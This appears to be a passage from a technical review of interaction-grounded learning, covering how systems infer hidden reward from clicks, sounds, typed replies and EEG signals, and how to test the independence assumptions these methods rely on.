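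The method assumes that a searcher's behaviour depends on satisfaction alone and not on which result it was. This is full conditional independence with search results in place of contexts and actions. In an invented example, satisfied searchers stay on the page 80 percent of the time and dissatisfied ones 20 percent. On a result that satisfies 80 percent of its visitors, 68 percent stay, and on a result that satisfies 10 percent, 26 percent stay. The company knows only these two staying rates and the two satisfaction rates, but it can calculate

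(0.68 − 0.26) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.6,

which is the slope of "stayed" as a reward decoder. The slope is positive because the raters preferred the result where more people stayed.

Clustering without the ratings can find the wrong division. Wager and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of clicks whose satisfaction rates are 80, 60 and 10 percent. A standard algorithm split the clicks roughly at right angles to the division that best separates satisfied clicks from dissatisfied ones.

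Another simple approach gives every click the average label of its group, but this understates how much satisfaction differs between searchers who stayed and those who left. In the example above, with equal numbers of clicks on the two results, it would put satisfaction at 61 percent among those who stayed and 31 percent among those who left, while the true figures are 77 and 17 percent. Wager and colleagues instead treat each click's satisfaction as unknown. They alternate between estimating the probability that each click satisfied the searcher, given the searcher's behaviour and the group's rate, and re-estimating how satisfied and dissatisfied searchers behave.

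The researchers used exit polls from the 1984 US presidential election to compare the results with true answers. They gave the method the income bracket, union membership and race of 8,082 voters in 42 states, and each state's share of votes for Ronald Reagan, but no individual votes. They repeatedly trained it on 21 states and tested it on the other 21.

| Method | Votes predicted wrongly |
|---|---|
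| Same prediction for every voter | 41% |
| State average as each voter's label | 39% |
| Wager and colleagues' method | 33% |
| Training on individual votes | 31% |

State averages thus gave four-fifths of the improvement that individual votes did. The researchers also applied the method to millions of clicks from the internet company whose problem had prompted the work. The election is the better test because nobody knew which of those clicks reflected satisfaction.

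In a simulation with 500 groups and 100 clicks in each, the method did well even when it used the average ratings only as a starting point and then ignored them. With five clicks in each group, ignoring the ratings led it to exaggerate the differences between behaviours. So with enough clicks per group, the ratings mainly determine which of several possible clusterings the method finds, and the clicks determine the details.

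### A few labelled reactions

A designer can identify the success group faster with labels for single reactions. In the ten tasks, one reaction known to follow a right guess is enough, because it shows the success digit. A reaction to a wrong guess excludes only one digit, and digits repeat, so a designer who had only failures would need about 25 of them on average to exclude all nine failure digits.

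Where joint learning has narrowed the choice to a decoder and its reverse, a few labels can be enough to choose between them, even if the decoder is imperfect. If the decoder is right 80 percent of the time after either outcome, a majority vote among five labelled reactions chooses the correct direction with probability 0.94, and nine labels raise this to 0.98. But a decoder that is right only 55 percent of the time would need about 270 labels to reach 0.95.

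These numbers are small, but they add up when the labeling has to be repeated. If every listener uses different sounds, each listener needs separate labels, and a brain signal needs new labels when it drifts. Maghakian and colleagues' dislike button avoids this repeated labeling because it means the same thing for everyone and users press it without being asked.

### Using the structure of the task

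Brain-computer interfaces can sometimes do without labels because the designer knows which tasks are possible. In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) asked eight people to watch a cursor on a grid of 25 squares while electrodes recorded their EEG. Each person could see the target square, but the program controlling the cursor wasn't given the target's location. Every three seconds or so, the cursor moved one square or signalled that it had reached the target, and the person mentally judged whether that was correct. The program started with no examples of either judgement in that person's EEG.

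For each possible target, the program worked out which of its past actions would have been correct and labelled the brain signals accordingly. It then trained a decoder on all the signals but one, checked how well the decoder fitted the remaining signal, and repeated this for every signal. The fit is best under the true target, where signals with the same label resemble one another, because under a wrong target each label usually covers a mixture of approval and disapproval. Until it had identified the target, the program chose moves that would reduce the uncertainty, using a planning method from *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014).

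The researchers also used the recordings to simulate a standard interface, which begins with a calibration session. The table gives averages over the eight people, each of whom watched 500 cursor actions.

| | Without calibration | Simulated standard calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before reaching the first target | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets reached | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Wrong targets reached | 1.5 | 0.1 |

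After the first target, the program had labelled examples and needed only about 60 actions for each further target. The standard interface used an average of 202 of its 500 actions for calibration, which would take up a smaller share of a longer session. The standard interface also made far fewer mistakes. Results varied widely between people. One person's cursor reached 16 correct targets and 2 wrong ones, while another's reached 2 correct and 2 wrong.

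This method fails on symmetric tasks. Suppose the target must be in one of two opposite corners and the cursor can only move. Every step towards one corner is a step away from the other, so the labels for one target are the reverse of the labels for the other. Both sets of labels produce equally good decoders, so the program can't distinguish approval from disapproval. In the experiment, the "target reached" action prevented this. If the program signals arrival in the middle of the grid, it is wrong whichever corner is the target, so the next brain signal is an example of a response to an error.

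Iturrate and colleagues also used the fact that EEG signals have more power on average after errors than after correct actions. Their program favoured targets under which the stronger signals were labelled "error". They describe an earlier calibration-free interface for spelling that used a rarity condition for brain signals. It relied on knowing that only one in six of its flashes should produce the response the program had to detect.

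In Grizou's vault, not knowing the sign adds only about one press. Suppose the user has two buttons, one for each colour, and the vault colours every digit at random before each press. If the buttons were marked, a wrong digit would remain possible after n presses with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With unmarked buttons, a digit also remains possible if its colour was the opposite of the right digit's colour every time, so the probability is 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. One extra press brings it back to 2⁻ⁿ. Not knowing the sign slowed the EEG program much more, because the program also had to learn what two noisy signals looked like.

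A list of possible tasks shows which group of feedback means success only if it leaves out the mirror image of the true task. The vault's list leaves it out, because two digits almost never have opposite colours on every press. The speaker's designer has no such list, because an owner might like any combination of programmes and hours, and another owner might like its mirror image. Assuming that random programmes usually fail rules out half of these combinations.

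### Language models as readers of feedback

Typed replies need less help because their wording usually shows whether the user is satisfied. A language model learns from its training text that "thanks, that fixed it" expresses satisfaction and "that's still wrong" does not. The outside information comes from the millions of people who wrote that text. WildReward and the pretrained decoders of Zhang and colleagues both relied on it. Such a decoder doesn't depend on the assumption that random answers fail, so it could learn from a chatbot whose answers are mostly good, where the 2021 rule would pick the wrong group of feedback as success.

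Misread replies slow learning. If a model reads 10 percent of satisfied replies as complaints and 30 percent of dissatisfied ones as praise, its slope is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the learner needs about 2.8 times as much data as with a perfect decoder. This holds only if the misreadings don't depend on the answer. It is harder to establish how often a model misreads real replies. Zhang and colleagues' simulated customers can't be used to estimate this, since one model can probably recognize another's complaints easily. Discarding ambiguous replies, as WildReward did, removes some of the noise but also removes those users' opinions.

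In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the learner has a way to interpret feedback. Their learner tries actions and receives text instead of a reward. Each of its hypotheses is a written description of the task, such as "the user enjoys fantasy films made this century", from which it can work out the reward of every action. A hypothesis verifier takes an action, the feedback and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they are not. For example, if the learner recommends a new fantasy film and the user replies "not more dragons", the verifier should penalize the hypothesis about fantasy films.

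Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses whose average penalty is clearly above the lowest. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis with the highest predicted reward and takes the best action under it. Xu and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), multiplied by factors that depend on the number of distinct hypotheses and how informative the feedback is. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set and that the feedback is unbiased, meaning no other hypothesis has a lower average penalty than the true one.

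Under these assumptions, text can be better than a reward. Suppose the learner must find a hidden sequence of five steps, with ten options for each. The table shows how the difficulty, as Xu and colleagues measure it, grows with the number of options S and steps L.

| Feedback | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | S^L | 100,000 |
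| Position of the first mistake | S · L | 50 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

A decoder that reduced each reply to success or failure would put the learner in the first row even if the user had written out the solution. Xu and colleagues criticize interaction-grounded learning for treating everything in the feedback except the reward as a distraction.

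In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, as the verifier. They asked it to write several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far, then score possible actions under each one. In Battleship and Minesweeper, this generally earned more reward than asking the model for one line of reasoning and one move. The theorem assumes the verifier is reliable, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not propose plausible hypotheses or score actions fairly.

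The verifier can't do the same for the speaker's owner. Suppose one hypothesis describes the programmes she likes at each hour and says she hums when pleased, while another reverses all her likes and dislikes and says she hums when annoyed. Every hum and click is equally consistent with both, so the verifier can never rule out either. Xu and colleagues' measure of difficulty is then infinite, so their bound gives no guarantee.

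Typed words can fail in a similar way when a user means something unusual by them. A user who writes "great, thanks" after every bad answer violates the unbiased-feedback assumption, and a verifier that interprets the words literally will discard the true hypothesis. Inverse kinematics could learn this habit from which answers provoke the phrase, but only if random answers usually fail.

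## Whether the independence assumptions hold in real feedback

Outside information can determine which of two groups of feedback means success, but only after the learner has found the right two groups. In joint learning, the learner finds them by looking for reactions that its actions can change. This works only if actions affect reactions solely through the reward.

Suppose a smart speaker offers ten programmes, one of which suits its owner at any given hour. She hums after 80 percent of successes and 20 percent of failures, so a decoder that counts hums as successes has a slope of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The best policy raises the success rate from 0.1 to 1, which gives the correct pair of policy and decoder a decoded advantage of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But one of the programmes is loud dance music, and she raises her voice over it. Her reactions are loud 90 percent of the time during dance music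 and 10 percent of the time otherwise, which averages 18 percent under random choice. If the decoder counts loud reactions as successes instead, always playing dance music has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. This is larger than 0.54, so the learner plays dance music all day, however rarely she enjoys it. The example meets the 2021 method's requirement that random choices mostly fail, and violates only the independence assumption.

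### The line-segment test

The speaker's records can sometimes show that an independence assumption is false. Under full conditional independence, every context and action produces a mixture of the same two distributions of feedback, p₁ after success and p₀ after failure. The context and action affect only the success rate, which determines where the mixture falls on the line segment from p₀ to p₁. If the distributions for three context-action pairs do not lie on one line, the assumption is false.

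Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014), in *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models*, derived the same restriction for economic data. Choose two context-action pairs, w₀ and w₁, with different feedback. For any other pair w, the ratio

[P(y | w) − P(y | w₀)] / [P(y | w₁) − P(y | w₀)]

must be the same for every reaction y whose frequency differs between w₀ and w₁. The ratio measures how far w lies along the line from w₀ to w₁, and that distance depends only on the success rates. The invented percentages below show how the test works.

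| Time | Speaker plays | Hums | Clicks | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | News | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Evening | News | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Evening | Music | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Morning | Music | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Let morning news be w₀ and evening news be w₁. For evening music, the ratio is 0.5 for hums, clicks and silence, so that row lies halfway between the two news rows. For morning music, the ratio is 0.5 for hums, 1 for clicks and −0.5 for silence. Because these differ, no two distributions can produce all four rows, and full independence is false. A designer who counted only hums would have missed this, because hums make up 40 percent of both music rows.

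The test needs at least three kinds of reaction and three context-action pairs. With only two kinds of reaction, each distribution is a single number and the data always pass the test. The choice of categories also matters. Sorting the dance music listener's reactions into just hums and clicks would hide the problem, but splitting each of those into loud and soft would reveal it.

Measured frequencies never lie exactly on a line. With 20 reactions per row, the result for morning music could easily be chance, but with 200 the departure from the line would be about three times its standard error. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) provides a general test for such noisy tables. The test estimates the table's rank, which is the number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums. Points on one line give a rank of at most two. According to *Probability matrices, non-negative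 rank, and parameterizations of mixture models* (2009), any probability table with a rank of at most two can be written as a mixture of two genuine distributions. The same table can't support a stricter test, because some two-valued cause fits the points exactly whenever they lie on a line.

### Separate lines for actions and users

If feedback may also depend on the action, each programme has its own p₁ and p₀ and therefore its own line. For example, the distributions for music at different hours must lie on one line, and those for news on another. If feedback may depend on the user instead, each user has their own line, which must contain the distributions of that user's reactions to every programme.

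The four rows above rule out full independence but neither of these weaker assumptions, because each programme and each time of day has only two rows, and two points always lie on a line. The designer would need a third time of day to test the per-action version, and a third programme to test the version that lets feedback depend on the context. Testing either assumption for individual users also requires pooling rounds in which other parts of the context differ, so the designer must assume that a user's reactions mean the same thing in every round.

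All these tests rely on the reward having only two values. Zjawin, Wolfe and Spekkens (2021), in *Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models*, showed that the number of values a hidden variable can take limits the dependence it can explain. In their example, two observed variables each take three values. They never match, and the other six combinations are equally likely. For the speaker, this would mean that each of three programmes is followed by two of three sounds equally often and never by the remaining one. No two-valued hidden cause can produce this pattern, but a three-valued one can produce any table with three sounds.

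This makes the three-level reward that Maghakian and colleagues used for recommender systems hard to test. For each user, the data can contradict the independence assumption only if they include at least four kinds of reaction and four items. The image recommender in their production test recorded exactly four kinds of reaction: clicks, likes, dislikes and no response. Rank is also less informative here, because some tables of rank three require a hidden cause with four values. If satisfaction can take any number of levels, no table of reactions can refute the assumption.

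### Causes other than reward

Even if the morning music row had fallen on the line, the designer wouldn't know p₁ and p₀, because the line through the other rows can be extended until the share of some sound reaches zero. If hums mean success, p₁ could contain anywhere from 55 to 85 percent hums, and p₀ anywhere from 0 to 25 percent. Morning news might please the owner every time or only half the time. But Henry and colleagues showed that the data determine the mixing proportions up to a shift and a scale, which is enough to choose actions once someone decides which end of the line means success.

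A more serious problem is that the test can't identify what moves the feedback along the line. Suppose the owner's sounds depend only on whether a programme surprises her. If S(x, a) is the probability of surprise, and q₁ and q₀ are the distributions of sounds with and without it, then

P(y | x, a) = S(x, a) · q₁(y) + (1 − S(x, a)) · q₀(y).

This has the same form as the mixture of p₁ and p₀, so it passes the test with any amount of data. If random programmes seldom surprise her, it also satisfies the assumption that random actions usually fail. The learner then finds the policy that surprises her most. If she prefers her usual programmes, that policy could have a decoded success rate near 1 and a true value near 0.

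The assumption can also be false while every point stays on the line. If the owner hums along to disliked music with exactly the mix of sounds she makes when pleased, each music row moves along the line towards the success end. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* has to assume that such coincidences don't occur.

Dislikes rose under Maghakian and colleagues' two-level learner, and the cause may have been how strongly users reacted rather than reward.

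Brain signals can also have more than one cause. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* reports that the brain produces error-related potentials after a person's own mistakes as well as a machine's. An interface trained to avoid these signals might favour actions that lead the user to make fewer mistakes, even if other actions were more useful. Xie and colleagues give the example of asking a patient in a coma whether they are happy. The recorded response may reflect hearing the question as well as being happy.

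### Limits of testing when the reward is visible

A designer might try to check the assumption by asking users to rate each outcome. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) shows that this can still be difficult. Suppose we observe X, Y and Z and want to test whether X and Y are independent given Z. A test with a 5 percent significance level must wrongly reject independence at most 5 percent of the time, whichever independent distribution produced the data. The paper proves that if Z is continuous and the distributions are otherwise unrestricted, such a test also detects any given form of dependence at most 5 percent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5 percent of the time.

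A continuous Z never takes exactly the same value twice, so the analyst has to compare observations with similar values of Z. The small remaining differences could explain any apparent link between X and Y. This is true even when the dependence is substantial. Shah and Peters describe a dependent distribution that differs from every independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability it gives to some event.

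The theorem doesn't apply if Z has only a few possible values. With an observed yes-or-no reward, the designer could test full independence by checking whether the owner's sounds vary with the time or programme, separately among the successes and the failures. The designer could test the per-action version the same way after sorting by programme. The per-user version is harder to test if the context includes something continuous, such as a brain recording, because the test must also hold that context fixed. Conditional independence is also testable when the analyst knows the distribution of X given Z. But a learner that knows how often it chooses each action in each context still doesn't know how often it chose each action among the successes, because that depends on which actions succeed.

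When the reward is hidden, the designer can't sort the rounds into successes and failures. Shah and Peters' result still allows useful tests if the analyst can justify assumptions about how X and Y depend on Z. But no such test can distinguish surprise from pleasure when both would produce identical records.

### Clicks and dwell time

The independence assumptions all allow noisy feedback, so a click on a disliked article doesn't by itself violate them. If readers clicked on every disliked article at the same low rate, and on every liked article at the same higher rate, clicks would still rank articles correctly. The problem arises when these rates depend on the article, as with clickbait headlines, which attract clicks from readers whom the article will disappoint.

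Maghakian and colleagues cite a 2018 study of online news reading in which users clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15 percent of the time. Their shorter paper cites laboratory studies of news reading and Spotify listening in which users disliked half of the content they clicked on. The figures may differ because the first counts only strong dislike. Both show that clicks are poor evidence of satisfaction. Testing independence would also require knowing how much the click rate varies between equally disliked articles, which neither figure measures.

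Studies that collect both behaviour and ratings could test whether the independence assumptions hold. In *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming*, people read lists of news articles of varying quality on a phone. The researchers recorded their behaviour and asked how much they liked each article and how good they thought it was. Lower quality made people like an article less. An analyst with such data could take the articles that readers rated equally and check whether their behaviour still depended on the article.

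Dwell time, or how long someone stays on a page, violates independence more clearly. Maghakian and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found that topic, readability and length significantly affected dwell time, although satisfied users also tended to stay longer. A reader may finish a short weather warning in 15 seconds and be satisfied, or spend two minutes on a long article before giving up. The common rule that a click is meaningful if the user stays at least 30 seconds would misclassify both. Adjusting for length would help in these cases but would leave the effects of topic and readability. Whether a user copies a chatbot's answer may also depend on more than satisfaction, since users have more reason to copy good code than a good explanation.

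User groups also behave differently. Maghakian and colleagues cite studies in which older users' click-through rate was more than three times that of younger users, and in which men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube videos. These differences don't prove that the same reaction means different things in different groups. Older users may click more because they like more of what they see. Both groups could then lie on the same line, with older users closer to the success end. Researchers would need satisfaction ratings from each group to tell the two explanations apart.

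Recommender feedback probably comes closest to meeting the per-user assumption, though dwell time fits it poorly. Like and dislike buttons probably fit it best because their meaning should change little between items.

### Brain signals

In 2021, Xie and colleagues considered full independence reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has personal ways of expressing approval, but not for EEG. EEG is autocorrelated, meaning each reading resembles those just before it, so brain activity recorded as context can carry over into the feedback. This carry-over violates both full independence and the per-action assumption. It is consistent with the per-context assumption, but that assumption is violated if the feedback contains the brain's response to seeing the action. A single recording can contain both influences and so violate all three assumptions.

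Autocorrelation also makes the line test less reliable. If each measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with each further step, 300 measurements estimate an average only about as precisely as 100 independent ones. A test that treated them as 300 independent measurements would indicate a departure from the line too often.

Neuroscientists commonly use regression to remove known influences from a signal. They predict the signal from the experimental conditions, subtract the prediction, and analyse the remainder, called the residual. Xie and colleagues suggest that this can make EEG data approximately satisfy full independence. But it can also remove part of the reward signal. Suppose a brain signal averages 1 after success and 0 after failure, and music adds another 0.5. If music succeeds 60 percent of the time and news 20 percent, the signal averages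 1.1 after music and 0.2 after news. Subtracting these averages removes both the 0.5 caused by the sound of the music and the 0.4 difference caused by its higher success rate. The learner can still find out when each programme works best, but not that music works better overall.

Regression can also remove too little. Shah and Peters give an example in which X and Y are each the product of a shared variable Z and separate random noise. X and Y are independent given Z, and both average zero at every value of Z, so regression on Z subtracts nothing. The residuals remain related because both vary more widely when Z is far from zero. If a programme made a brain signal more variable without changing its average, regression would not remove that influence either. Shah and Peters' test checks only whether the residuals are correlated. They also emphasize that choosing a suitable regression method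 takes knowledge of the problem.

Brain signals also drift. *Learning from label proportions in brain-computer interfaces* (Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to changes in motivation, attention, fatigue, mental state, learning and electrode contact. Drift can move both p₁ and p₀, so recordings from Monday and Friday may fall on different lines even if each day's recordings satisfy the assumption.

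Their experiment shows how careful design can reduce these problems. Thirteen people each spelled a 63-character sentence three times by focusing on one character at a time in a grid of flashing symbols. The brain responds differently to a flash that includes the chosen character, called a target. The program wasn't told which flashes were targets, but the researchers arranged two kinds of sequence, in which 3 of 8 and 2 of 18 flashes were targets. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average responses to targets and non-targets, the average responses in the two kinds of sequence are

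μ₁ = (3/8)μ₊ + (5/8)μ₋

μ₂ = (1/9)μ₊ + (8/9)μ₋.

Solving these equations gives μ₊ = 3.37μ₁ − 2.37μ₂ and μ₋ = −0.42μ₁ + 1.42μ₂. The known proportions determine both average responses and which one is the response to targets. The program trained a classifier from these averages and, without a calibration session, spelled an average of 84.5 percent of characters correctly.

The method assumes that μ₊ and μ₋ are the same in both kinds of sequence, which is full independence applied to averages. Brighter flashes produce different responses, so Hübner and colleagues added ten blank symbols to the grid and lit twelve symbols in every flash. They also mixed the two kinds of sequence at random while the person spelled each character, so that drift would affect both about equally. Their data can't test the assumption, because two averages always lie on a line. A third kind of sequence, with targets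 in a quarter of the flashes, could test it, because its average should lie about 53 percent of the way from μ₂ to μ₁ if the assumption holds.

Within one session under such controlled conditions, brain responses can come close to full independence. Everyday use is less controlled. *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* (Yasuhara and Nambu, 2025) describes the effect of external and contextual factors on detecting error responses as poorly understood, especially when people use an interface while doing something else. If a second task weakens the response to errors, the same failure will produce different feedback in different contexts. When the user also sees a changing guess on a screen, the per-action assumption fits best, provided little activity carries over from the context.

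### Real and simulated reactions

The table lists the closest assumption for each kind of feedback and the experiments that have used it.

| Feedback | Closest assumption | Tests with real users | Tests with simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's sounds or gestures | Full independence | None in the IGL papers | Digit images standing in for reactions |
| Clicks, likes and dislikes | Per user | Image recommender with millions of interactions | Facebook news readers and five-signal recommender users |
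| EEG in a controlled session | Full independence, approximately | 8 people steering a cursor and 13 people spelling | Artificial data for the speller |
| Brain activity while seeing a guess | Per action | None in the IGL papers | 666 fMRI trials |

Most of the IGL simulations built in the assumption they relied on. The noisy digit experiments that broke full independence used artificial rules to do it, so neither kind of simulation shows how real people react.

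The EEG experiments are better evidence because the researchers knew which character or target each person had in mind and could check the program's choices against it. The speller and Iturrate and colleagues' cursor were both right much more often than wrong, so brain responses must have been consistent enough across conditions for these tasks, even if they weren't exactly independent. The image recommender's choices can't be checked this way because its records don't include users' satisfaction.
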